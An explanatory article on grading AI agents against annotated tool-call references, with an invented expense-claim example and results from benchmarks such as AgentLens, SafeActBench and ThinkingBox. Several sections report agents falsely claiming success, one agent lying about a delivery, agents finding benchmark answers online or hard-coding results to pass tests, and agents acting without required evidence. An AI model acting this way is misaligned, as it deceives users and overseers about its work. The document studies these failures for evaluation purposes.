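# Grading AI agents against annotated minimal tool interactions

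## What is an annotation of minimal tool interactions?

An annotation of minimal tool interactions is attached to a test task for an AI agent and lists the tool calls or pieces of intermediate evidence that a sound solution needs. A grader, usually a program, compares what the agent did with this list. Test designers write such annotations because a correct result doesn't show whether the agent worked carefully, worked very inefficiently, got lucky, or broke a rule.

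*A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a backbone large language model joined to a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to external tools and returns the results. Each request, known as a tool call, names a function (open a file, search a mailbox, change a database entry) and includes arguments, such as the name of the file or the words to search for. A trajectory, sometimes called a transcript or a trace, is the full record of one run: the tool calls, their results, the agent's messages and its final answer.

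A read action, such as searching a mailbox, only obtains information, while a write action, such as sending an email, changes something in the environment. *ToolTalk* (Farn and Shin, 2023), an early test of conversational assistants, separates the two because mistaken write actions can do more harm. An unnecessary search may still turn up something useful, but deleting the wrong alarm can make the user oversleep, and some actions cannot be undone.

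A run also ends with both a final answer, which is what the agent tells the user, and a final state, which is how it leaves the environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A final-result check covers the answer, the state or both, but not the steps that led to them.

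### An expense claim and four runs

The following task is invented, but *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) opens with a similar expense audit. An employee has claimed €48 for a dinner with a client. A spreadsheet holds the claimed amount, a photograph shows the receipt, and a policy document sets a limit of €60 for such dinners. The agent must decide whether to approve the claim, which it should, then enter the decision in the expenses database and tell the employee.

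An annotator works through the task and lists five calls: read the claimed amount, read the receipt, read the policy, record the decision, and notify the employee. Four agents then attempt the same task.

| Run | What the agent does | Calls | Has the agent seen the policy? | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes exactly the five listed calls | 5 | Yes | Correct |
| B | Makes the five listed calls, four repeated reads, and three calls that fail on a mistyped file name | 12 | Yes | Correct |
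| C | Reads the claim and the receipt, guesses that the policy allows the dinner, records and notifies | 4 | No | Correct |
| D | Reads all three files with one script, records and notifies | 3 | Yes | Correct |

All four runs end with an approved claim in the database and a message to the employee about it, so a check of the final result gives them the same mark. A finance manager would probably be content with A and D, complain about B, and want to know why C approved a payment without looking up the limit. Counting calls alone would not identify the better runs either, because C makes fewer calls than A.

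### What the annotation record holds

An entry in a reference annotation usually has four parts: a call, or a claim that some call should establish; the acceptable arguments; the other entries it depends on; and an acceptance check, which the grader uses to decide whether the run has satisfied the entry. A fairly complete record for the expense claim could look like this.

| Call | Acceptable arguments | Depends on | Acceptance check |
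|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claimed amount | The spreadsheet row for this claim | Nothing | The output shown to the agent contains €48 |
| Read the receipt | The photograph filed with this claim | Nothing | The agent has seen the total of €48 |
| Read the policy | The section on client dinners | Nothing | The agent has seen the €60 limit |
| Record the decision | This claim's number, with the value "approved" | The three reads | The database lists the claim as approved |
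| Notify the employee | This employee's address, with any wording that reports the approval | The recorded decision | The outbox holds such a message |

Real records are often less detailed. Anthropic's sample file for a customer-refund task lists three required calls, which verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation. Only the refund has a condition on its arguments. A separate check tests whether the final state has a resolved ticket and a processed refund. A second sample, for repairing a login flaw in a program, requires the agent to read some file in the authentication folder, edit a file and run the tests. Anthropic notes that these samples show the full range of graders for illustration, and that in practice developers of coding agents rely mostly on unit tests (small programs that check the finished code) and a language model that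 grades overall code quality.

Annotating arguments takes more thought than listing the calls, because the annotator has to decide which differences count before seeing the runs. When an email must go to several people, the order of the addresses is irrelevant, so Farn and Shin compare the set of recipients. They also accept any value for an optional argument that the annotator left empty. For example, the description field of a calendar event rarely matters when the user never mentioned a description.

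*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) writes a reference as a pair *G* = (*C*, *E*), where *C* is the set of reference calls and *E* is the set of dependencies between them. In that paper's simplest case, a request to work out (5+6)*3, *C* contains one call to a calculator and *E* is empty. For the expense claim, *C* has five calls and *E* has four dependencies: one from each of the three reads to the recording of the decision, and one from the recording to the notification. The reads don't depend on one another, so an agent may make them in any of six orders. An annotation that fixed a single order would wrongly fail an agent that used any of the other five.

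### From reasoning steps to tool calls

Researchers were grading the steps of mathematical reasoning separately from the final answer before tests of tool use became common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) counted both wrong final answers to grade-school problems and faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. A model trained only on the correctness of its answers and a model trained to imitate human solutions gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But human annotators found faulty steps in 19.8% of the first model's correct solutions and 11.4% of the second's, though these estimates are noisy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps on harder problems, and found that a grading model trained on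 them picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers. In the same year, tests of tool use began to grade individual calls in a similar way. For *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had annotators write 753 calls across 314 dialogues, and counted a model's call as correct if it made the same database query or change and returned the same result. *ToolTalk* followed with 78 conversations and a set of ground-truth calls for each user request. Yehudai and colleagues place ToolAlpaca, ToolBench and the first version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), all from 2023 and 2024, in an early stage of fairly simple one-step tasks and rule-based matching. Later tests added multi-turn conversations and calls that need the output of earlier calls.

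In mathematics, annotators labeled the reasoning steps of a particular solution, so each new solution needed new labels. For tool use, they write a reference annotation for the task, which can be used to grade any number of runs by any number of agents. However, the annotator must anticipate solutions that nobody has produced yet, and it is easy to miss one. The annotator who listed three separate reads did not think of a script, as Run D shows.

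### Four forms of reference

The most direct form is a list of calls, like the annotator's five. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes the stored answer in BFCL as the target calls with their arguments and a note on whether their order matters. The paper's checker ignores trivial differences, such as how a number is written, then scores an exact match 1 and anything else 0. Such a list is quick to write and check, but it commits the grader to one way of dividing up the work.

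A list of write actions leaves out the reads. For the expense claim, it would have two entries, the recorded decision and the notification. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, uses this kind of list in its Gaia2 benchmark because different reads can lead to the same correct changes. The agent is then free to gather information in any way, or to gather none.

The entries in an evidence graph are facts, intermediate results and required states, with links to show which supports which. Here the entries would include "the claimed amount is €48", "the receipt total is €48", "the limit is €60" and, supported by those three, "the claim is payable". Liu and colleagues build their benchmark, TAE-Bench, on such graphs, and each entry has an identifier, a list of its supporting entries and an executable check. The graph is the same whether the agent learned the limit by opening the policy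 or by printing it from a script.

The remaining form is a shortest route computed by a program rather than supplied by a person. The designer describes the environment completely enough for the program to search every possible sequence of calls and return the fewest calls that lead to success, as *DetourBench* (2026) does. For the expense claim, with a scripting tool available, the minimum is three calls, provided the designer forbids the agent to record a decision before it has seen the evidence. Without that condition, the search would return two calls, "record" and "notify", because the agent could guess the right decision without seeing the evidence. *DetourBench* therefore makes the required evidence a precondition of reaching the goal.

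A benchmark can combine these forms. Anthropic's samples pair a list of calls with a check on the final state, and an evidence graph can contain required states as well as facts. The choice of form still determines which of the four runs a grader can tell apart.

### Three senses of "minimal"

Authors use "minimal" for at least three properties of a reference, and a reference can have one without the others.

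An annotation may be minimal in the sense that none of its calls can be removed. The annotator's five-call list is irreducible in this way, because removing any of the three reads leaves the decision without support, and removing either write action makes the final state wrong. An annotator can test for this by removing the entries one at a time and checking whether the task still has a sound solution.

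A stronger property is that no shorter route exists. The five-call list lacks it, since Run D took only three calls. A shortest route is always irreducible, because removing an unnecessary call would make it shorter, but an irreducible route may be far from the shortest. Where designers know the true minimum, they can compare agents against it. *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), whose tasks require an agent to work through a web of dependent tools, reports the minimum number of calls as a theoretical lower bound beside the number each model used. The models averaged between 13 and 25 calls per task at difficulty level 5, and between 101 and 214 at level 20. Without a known minimum, a reader could see that some models used twice as many calls as others, but could not tell whether even the model with the fewest calls had made unnecessary ones.

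"Minimal" can also mean that the agent has just enough evidence to justify the result. This depends on what the agent knows when it decides, not on how many calls it made. The results of runs A and D rest on the same three facts, although one run took five calls and the other took three. In run B, the agent also had those facts but kept fetching them. In run C, it had too few facts to justify its result.

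*JET* (2026) measures this in agents that answer questions about large codebases. The researchers interrupt the agent after every step, force it to answer from what it has gathered so far, and score each answer against a reference. They call the earliest step with the highest score the "golden step" and treat all tool calls after it as over-exploration. On many questions in their test set, the agents kept exploring after the average score had levelled off.

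The procedure needs no list of required calls, but it treats evidence as sufficient once the agent can score well with it. In the expense claim example, an agent forced to answer after reading only the claim and the receipt may well say "approve" and receive full marks. Reading the policy would then count as over-exploration. Lucky guesses are presumably much rarer for detailed questions about code than for a choice between approving and refusing. When a guess has a fair chance of being right, as it does here, somebody has to write down that the decision requires the policy, because this can't be inferred from when the agent first answers correctly.

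## What does a check of the final result miss?

An agent's final answer is weak evidence on its own, because an agent can report work it has not done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a traveller who asks a support agent for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, which the traveller discovers at check-in.

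### When the answer and the state disagree

ThinkingBox is a test environment that Microsoft built to catch such failures. Every attempt starts from the same database records. The agent talks to a user played by a language model, who gives the booking reference only when asked. The agent can change records only through the tools supplied for the task. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the expected ones. The agent passes the quiet-room task only if the preference is on the booking and the support ticket is closed with the right resolution. A language model then checks only whether the reply told the traveller that the room is subject to availability. The benchmark has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy, and each model attempts each task 20 times.

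In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested in this environment, completed 66.5% of its attempts. They also sorted the failures of 14 models by main symptom. On average, 79.9% were tool errors or failed lookups from which the agent did not recover, and some agents carried on as if the failed call had worked. In another 10.3%, the agent made a change that went through but was incorrect, such as updating the wrong record, and sometimes still reported success.

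*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of the failures of agents designed to signal when they have finished. Language models used as judges often missed it, because they took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

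A check of the final state catches the empty booking field, but it can miss a false statement made earlier in the run. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route. In both, the agent first tried a route without permission, and the tool rejected the call. One agent admitted this to the user, while the other claimed that it had delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and delivered the clips. Both received full reward because the program checked only the choice of clips and the delivery receipt.

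Microsoft argues for testing outcomes rather than prescribing the agent's steps. A test that required four calls in a fixed order would fail an agent that opened the support ticket first, skipped an unnecessary profile lookup, or repeated a read after a temporary fault. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of calls. This is a good argument against requiring a fixed sequence, but it doesn't show that two runs with the same correct final state are equally good.

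### Lucky passes in software repair

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for differences among runs that had all passed. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software, where a run passes if its patch (the proposed code change) passes the project's tests. Their dataset had 2,614 runs of the OpenHands coding agent on 60 tasks, using eight models. Of these tasks, 47 had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Those 47 tasks account for 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

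The reference for each task comes from its passing runs. A program first labels every step as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on what has happened so far, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. The program then merges the runs, usually five, into a prefix tree acceptor. If two agents search for the same function and open the same file, but then one edits that function and the other edits its caller, the merged tree has a shared trunk for the first two steps and a branch for each edit. Steps need not be identical to merge. Two reads match if they cover the same function or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%, and searches with different tools match if they look for much the same thing. Every path from the root to an end of the tree is a way to do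 the task that is known to work.

A new run is then compared with a tree that was built without it. Its quality score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted sum of six parts:

*q* = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × completeness + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

Coverage is the share of the best-matching route's steps that the run contains. Coherence rewards progress from exploration to implementation to verification:

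coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries / all moves)

Completeness is the share of the four kinds of step in the reference that the run matched at least once, and order compares the sequence of these kinds. Alignment combines recall, the share of the reference steps that the run made in the right order, with precision, the share of the run's own steps that belong to the reference. A run that makes all six reference steps in order, plus two others, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 6/8, which combine to 0.86. Outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

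Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were "Ideal", with a score of 70 or more; 785 (69.1%) were "Solid", with a score from 47 up to 70; and 122 (10.7%) were "Lucky Passes", with a score below 47. Fixed rules sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories.

| Category | Runs | What happened | Runs with no verification | Mean tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A fix in eight steps or fewer, never tested | 19 | 34,000 |
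| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated attempts until one worked | 17 | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests did not expose | 18 | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused searching | 1 | 1,377,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sound approach missing from the tree | 2 | 233,000 |

Three models passed the same task from the Requests library for Python, but their runs differed widely. GPT-4o found the faulty line, repaired it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its changes, for a score of 88. Opus 4.6 made the edit, stopped after four steps without testing it, and scored 33. GPT-4.1 took 34 steps, mostly rereading and searching the same files, and scored 22.

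Ranking the models by the average quality of their passing runs gives a different order from ranking them by pass rate.

| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
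| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Opus 4.6 falls from third to sixth. Of its 35 Lucky Passes, 17 were minimal and unverified, so its typical weakness was finding a fix quickly and not testing it. GPT-4o rises from last to third, but it isn't the third-best agent, since it failed about two attempts in three. The order stayed the same when the researchers compared only the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't rise just because it passed easier tasks. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so these positions matter mainly as evidence that ranking agents by pass rate and ranking them by quality of process can give different results.

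### Is an untidy route a fault or only a style?

The evidence that something went wrong in a "Lucky" run varies by category. The 15 divergent but valid runs scored low mostly because of gaps in the reference, and 13 of them included some verification. Sahoo and colleagues call this the least worrying category, and without it the Lucky rate drops to 9.4%. Roughly 53% of all passing runs were orderly but had little structural overlap with the tree. The other parts of the score kept these runs out of the Lucky group, but a grader that measured only similarity to known routes would have marked many of them down.

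The 41 incomplete implementations are different because the patch itself is suspect. In one of them, according to the authors' reading of the log, the agent wrote a script to reproduce the problem and never edited the source file, yet the run counted as a pass. This looks at least as much like a defect in the tests as a defect in the route, and better tests would be the natural remedy. A correct patch can also be poor work. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined early 2025 agents on 18 tasks from two large repositories. The code often worked but was not usable as it stood, because of missing tests, formatting or general quality. A reviewer can find these faults in the patch without knowing how the agent got there.

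That leaves runs that reached a good patch by a poor route. It seems reasonable to call the route a matter of style if the agent ended up with adequate grounds for its result, and a fault if it did not. An agent that never tested its fix had less reason to believe it was finished, even though it was right, whereas one that took a detour and then tested its fix just wasted some effort. Sahoo and colleagues report missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but that figure appears to include runs that did only part of the expected checking. They counted 57 of the 122 Lucky Passes with no verification step at all, which is 5% of all passing runs. This is probably a better estimate of how many Lucky Passes had a clearly faulty process, although some of the 785 Solid runs may have skipped testing too.

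The boundary at 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose the value that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set, using a related score that leaves out the outcome. On the main set, that score ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one 76.6% of the time, so it is related to success. But seven annotators checked only the labels for the kinds of step, and nobody checked by hand whether the Lucky Passes were in fact lucky. The Lucky rate also depends on which runs are used to build the tree. It fell from 10.7% to 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt each tree from five randomly drawn runs by other models.

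### Acting before the evidence is in

Whether an agent had grounds for an action matters more when the action changes something outside a code repository. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, *SafeActBench*, whose standard example is a customer who asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent must identify the charge, verify that it is a duplicate and establish that the conditions for a refund hold. An agent that looks up charge C1 and then refunds C2 may choose the right tool, the right charge and the right amount. The final state is then correct, but the agent never established that C2 qualified.

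Each case in the benchmark has a hidden set of requirements *R*(*a*) for each action *a*. The action counts as supported if and only if every requirement in *R*(*a*) is established before *a* takes place. A program keeps an "Evidence Ledger", which links each fact to the call that produced it and to the charge, user or record it describes. An amount read from charge C1 therefore can't support a refund of charge C2, even if the two amounts are equal. The agent may gather the facts by any route, and the grading uses no language model.

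In 86 of the 656 cases, the agent only has to judge a proposed action. In 175 it should investigate and then take no action, in 131 it should take exactly one action, and in 264 it should take several actions that depend on one another. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two harnesses, and ran every case three times. The ten combinations judged 77.9% to 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly, but completed only 31.3% to 61.1% of the single-action cases.

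Agents made most of their errors before acting. In single-action runs where the agent tried to act, it did so before completing the required investigation 37.0% to 66.9% of the time, depending on the combination. When agents finished investigating first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of runs, and the remaining one in 83.3%. Investigating first may not fully explain these high success rates, since agents may complete their investigation more often on easy cases. The standard is also strict, because a single-action case requires about six and a half reads on average, and an agent that misses one counts as premature, just like an agent that makes none. The requirements were fairly reliable. Two annotators who examined 120 cases agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary. In a separate audit of 300 actions, reviewers overturned the program's verdict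 on five.

Final-state checks are hard to defend on the grounds that agents act early only when they can safely guess the rest, because agents often act even when a decisive record is missing. Lin and colleagues made one such record unavailable in 43 single-action cases, for three of the ten combinations. The agents acted less often than before, by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the evidence did influence them, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, although Lin and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the agent saw that the record was missing before it acted.

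### Judges that read only the reply

Many developers grade an agent by showing a language model the user's request and the agent's final reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures what such a judge can detect in a simulated customer-support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A scripted agent handles each request correctly. To make a faulty run, a program introduces one fault and replays the altered calls, so the correct label is known in advance. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault.

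Four of these types leave the reply unchanged. In these, the agent fetches the order again instead of the policy, looks up the policy for an invented product code, issues a refund without checking eligibility, or refunds an unauthorized amount. In the other two types, the agent stops early or adds an invented promise to its reply. Checking both the reply and the outcome would miss 125 of the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged, because the agent still pays the right refund or passes the case to a person as it should.

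A judge based on Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in each of the four types, which looks like partial success. But for these faults it was reading the same text as in the corresponding clean run, so it could not have detected anything. Mohammadi makes this visible with a measure called paired discrimination:

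Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge that tossed a coin would flag half of all faults and have an expected Δ of 0. The reply-only judge had a Δ of exactly 0 on all four types, and it flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs. When the same model saw the whole run and was told to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the clean runs. With only 100 clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

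The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi also showed the model every step while asking it only about the reply. Δ on the four types was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when the model was told to check each step, so the instruction mattered as well as access to the steps. The step-checking judge still missed most of the invented promises. It caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 cases. In one run it went through the steps, found the procedure correct, and missed a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the records.

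These results concern small models and a single environment. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, clean or not, even though it was shown every step. The faults were also inserted deliberately, so the results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. When the 14-billion-parameter model acted as the support agent in 60 episodes, a rule-based checker found 13 faulty ones. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which does affect the reply. The checker could not detect two of the six fault types, so it may have missed some faults. The experiment shows that a judge given only the reply cannot detect certain faults, while AgentLens and SafeActBench give a better idea of how common weak processes are.

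### Shortcuts in the logs

Some runs reach the right answer without attempting the task. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. They searched logs from several of the benchmarks with Docent, which uses language models to find specified kinds of behaviour in transcripts, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

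On AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information on the web, agents found the benchmark's own answers in eight cases, either on the dataset site HuggingFace or in a research paper online. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents hard-coded plausible results so that their code would pass the tests. The eight AssistantBench cases are so few among the many runs that they would hardly change a leaderboard, but the scores alone did not reveal them, and the number could grow as agents get better at searching.

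The logs also exposed faults in the tests. The prompt for one ready-made agent on an airline-support benchmark contained actual test examples, and the researchers noticed only after paying for the runs, which they then discarded. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, and a failure of this kind is weak evidence about an agent's ability.

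Failures can also differ in seriousness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details. In their own logs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

### Reasons to look at the process

A developer may want to grade an agent's process to diagnose problems or to assess reliability, cost or safety. Checking the final result instead works better for some of these purposes than for others.

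The most straightforward thing a check of the final result misses is why an agent failed. In SafeActBench, the model GLM-5.2 completed about the same share of single-action cases with each of two harnesses, 32.1% and 31.3%. With one harness, it acted too early in 66% of runs and almost never failed to act. With the other, it acted too early in 29% and took no action in 37%. A developer would need to make the first version more cautious and the second more willing to act, but the success rates don't show this difference.

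Running a task repeatedly and checking the final state each time is enough to measure how reliably an agent passes it. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks, so about 29% of its successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once. For Qwen3.8-27B, which passed 51.7% of its attempts but only 10.9% of the tasks every time, the figure is about 79%. Grading the process could help when a developer has only one run to go on, if a poor route predicts later failure. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably on larger or riskier jobs, but they did not test whether a Lucky Pass makes failure on the next attempt more likely.

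Counting an agent's tokens requires no annotation, but the total doesn't show which steps were unnecessary. In one AgentLens run, GPT-4.1 used 2.62 million tokens on a one-line fix. The tests had passed at step 43, and the agent took another 57 steps looking around the same directories. Low token use isn't a sign of careful work either. The Lucky Passes that used the fewest tokens were the ones in which the agent never tested its fix, so a developer who rewarded only low token use would encourage agents to skip testing.

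The safety case depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does harm. If a maintainer reviews every patch, an agent that skips its tests mostly shifts work to the maintainer. But a refund or payment may take effect before anyone reviews it. In that situation, an unsupported action is a fault even if it turns out to be correct, because the agent would have done the same thing if the facts had been different. In the expense-claim example, Run C would have approved the same €48 dinner under a €40 limit.

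## How is a run compared with a list of required tool calls?

The most direct way to grade a run is to check its tool calls against the annotator's list. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation service, defines three measures that score each run 1 or 0.

- Exact match requires the same calls as the reference, in the same order, with nothing added.
- In-order match requires every reference call in the listed order, but allows other calls in between.
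- Any-order match requires every reference call in any order, and also allows other calls.

Two further measures give partial credit:

precision = matched calls / all calls the agent made

recall = matched calls / all calls in the reference

The table below applies all five to the expense claim. It assumes that runs A and B make the five calls in the annotator's order, and that each reference call can match only one of the agent's calls.

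| Run | Exact match | In-order match | Any-order match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the five listed calls) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| B (the same five, plus seven wasted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/12 | 5/5 |
| C (never reads the policy) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/4 | 4/5 |
| D (reads all three files with a script) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

Run B's unnecessary calls lower its precision, and run C's recall is 80% because its agent guessed the policy instead of reading it. Run D's agent did read the policy, but its recall is only 40% because it opened three files with one script, which matches none of the three separate reads on the list. A developer who set the pass mark at 80% recall would therefore accept run C and reject run D.

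Combining the two measures doesn't solve this. AgentLens uses their harmonic mean in one part of its quality score. That mean is 1 for run A, 0.89 for run C, 0.59 for run B and 0.50 for run D, so run C comes second even though its agent approved a payment without looking up the limit.

### What counts as a match?

These figures also depend on how the grader counts repeated calls and matches calls to the reference. Google Cloud defines precision by counting how many of the agent's actions also appear in the reference. Taken literally, this includes the four repeated reads in run B and raises its precision from 5/12 to 9/12. If the grader compares only tool names, the three calls with a mistyped file name also match, and precision rises to 12/12. Comparing only names can also cause the grader to miss the guess in run C. If a single "open file" tool is used for all three files, its name appears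 in the run once the agent opens the claim or the receipt, so the grader may count the policy as read too.

Comparing arguments avoids some of these errors. In one of Google Cloud's sample records, the reference turns off device 2 but the agent turns off device 3, a mistake that comparing only tool names would miss. In another, the agent looks up the wrong user's preferences and then sets the living room to 23 degrees, as in the reference. Comparing arguments gives this run a precision and recall of one half, whereas checking only the thermostat would pass it.

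Whether to check the order of the calls is a separate choice. The five calls for the expense claim can come in 120 orders. In-order match accepts one of them, and any-order match accepts all 120, including those in which the agent records the decision before it has read anything. A dependency check is a compromise. It requires the agent to make call *u* before call *v* whenever *v* depends on *u*, which leaves six of the 120 orders for the expense claim.

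*Evaluation Criteria*, from the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), lists exact, in-order and any-order match, but no dependency check. It recommends exact match when any deviation counts as a failure, in-order match when certain key calls must come in sequence, and any-order match when order is irrelevant, as with five searches that can run in any order. Exact match is the default, so a version of run A that reads the policy before the receipt will fail unless the developer changes the setting. ADK also reports the number of tool calls in every test, but developers cannot set a pass mark for it. Run B would therefore pass under in-order match, and ADK would report its 12 calls alongside the result.

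### TRAJECT-Bench: writing the list before the request

An annotator normally starts from a task and works out the calls it needs. In *TRAJECT-BENCH*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) started from the calls and wrote tasks that need them, which made it possible to produce thousands of annotated tasks. They collected 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a source of software services for practical tasks, in ten domains such as travel, finance and music. They tested the tools, rewrote vague descriptions, and removed duplicates, since a reference becomes ambiguous when two tools do the same job.

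For "parallel" tasks, He and colleagues gave a language model a type of task, and it proposed a set of independent calls, usually three to ten or more, with all their arguments. They paired each set with a simple request that states what is needed and a hard one that only implies it. For "sequential" tasks, they drew a graph with an arrow from one tool to another if the first tool's output can serve as the second's input. They then wrote chains of tools by hand, and a language model filled in the details and the request. After automatic and human checks, there were 2,000 simple, 2,000 hard and 1,870 sequential requests.

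Exact match in this benchmark compares only tool names. "Inclusion" measures recall, the share of reference tool names that appear in the run, and a separate "usage" score compares the arguments. A language model also judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer. In the main tests, each model writes its calls as a list, with placeholders for results it does not yet have.

| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Answer judged correct, hard | Exact match, sequential |
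|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 49.8% | 80.7% |
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 66.8% | 51.7% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% | 66.9% | 45.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6% | 13.5% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 58.3% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the gaps between the columns are still informative. On hard requests, the judge accepted 38.0% of GPT-5 mini's answers, although only 15.5% of its runs matched the reference tools exactly. So in at least 22.5% of the hard tasks, the judge accepted the answer but exact match gave the run a zero. The model may have found another sound set of tools or added harmless calls, or the judge may have been lenient.

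Exact match also fell as the number of tools in the reference grew, most steeply between three and five. Part of any such decline occurs even if the agent is equally accurate on each tool, because a longer list gives it more chances to make a mistake. An agent that chose each tool correctly 95% of the time, independently, would match 86% of three-tool lists and 60% of ten-tool lists.

The calls show what went wrong. Four failures are common, according to He and colleagues: confusing similar tools, such as the search functions of Spotify and YouTube Music; choosing a tool without regard to its parameters; making redundant calls; and misreading the intent of an indirect request. One model, asked about an airport in Zurich, also fetched the codes of every airport in the database, which a check of the final answer might have missed.

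However, some failures on hard requests may come from the reference. One request asks for recent guest feedback from "a major U.S. hotel aggregator", and the reference requires Priceline. An agent that chose another American booking site would not match, although nothing in the request rules that site out. The reference call to Priceline returned an error and no reviews, so an agent could earn full credit for this step without obtaining any feedback.

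When the list comes first, the calls are also necessary only because somebody wrote a request to fit them. In one seven-step chain in the education domain, the agent takes a word from the title of a TED talk, looks it up in a slang dictionary, finds its Turkish translation, and looks that up in the same dictionary. This tests whether an agent can pass results from one tool to another, but it would be a poor model of efficient work.

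### EgoBench: two annotators and a final state

For *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the reference calls for 1,590 tasks. Each task comes with a short first-person video from a shop, kitchen, restaurant, warehouse or home. A user played by language models might point to a bottle in the video and ask the agent, if that wine costs more than $100, to add the cheapest sweet wine of the same origin to the cart. The agent must identify the bottle, look up its price and origin, search for the other wine, and add it to the cart.

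Two annotators independently wrote the key calls for each task, covering both reads and writes. They agreed in 96.92% of cases, and the researchers re-annotated the rest and settled the final version. The work was slow, at 2.2 tasks per person-hour. At that rate, one pass through the benchmark takes about 720 person-hours, and two take about 1,440.

A run passes the process check if the set of reference calls, τ\*, is contained in the set of calls the agent made, τ:

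τ\* ⊆ τ

The main score, joint success, requires a recall of 1, meaning that the run includes every required call. The run must also pass the result check, which requires the final database to be equivalent to the one that the reference calls produce. An agent can therefore make any number of extra reads within the limit of 200 calls, but an extra write that leaves the database in the wrong state makes the run fail. On the expense claim, runs A and B would pass, and C and D would fail.

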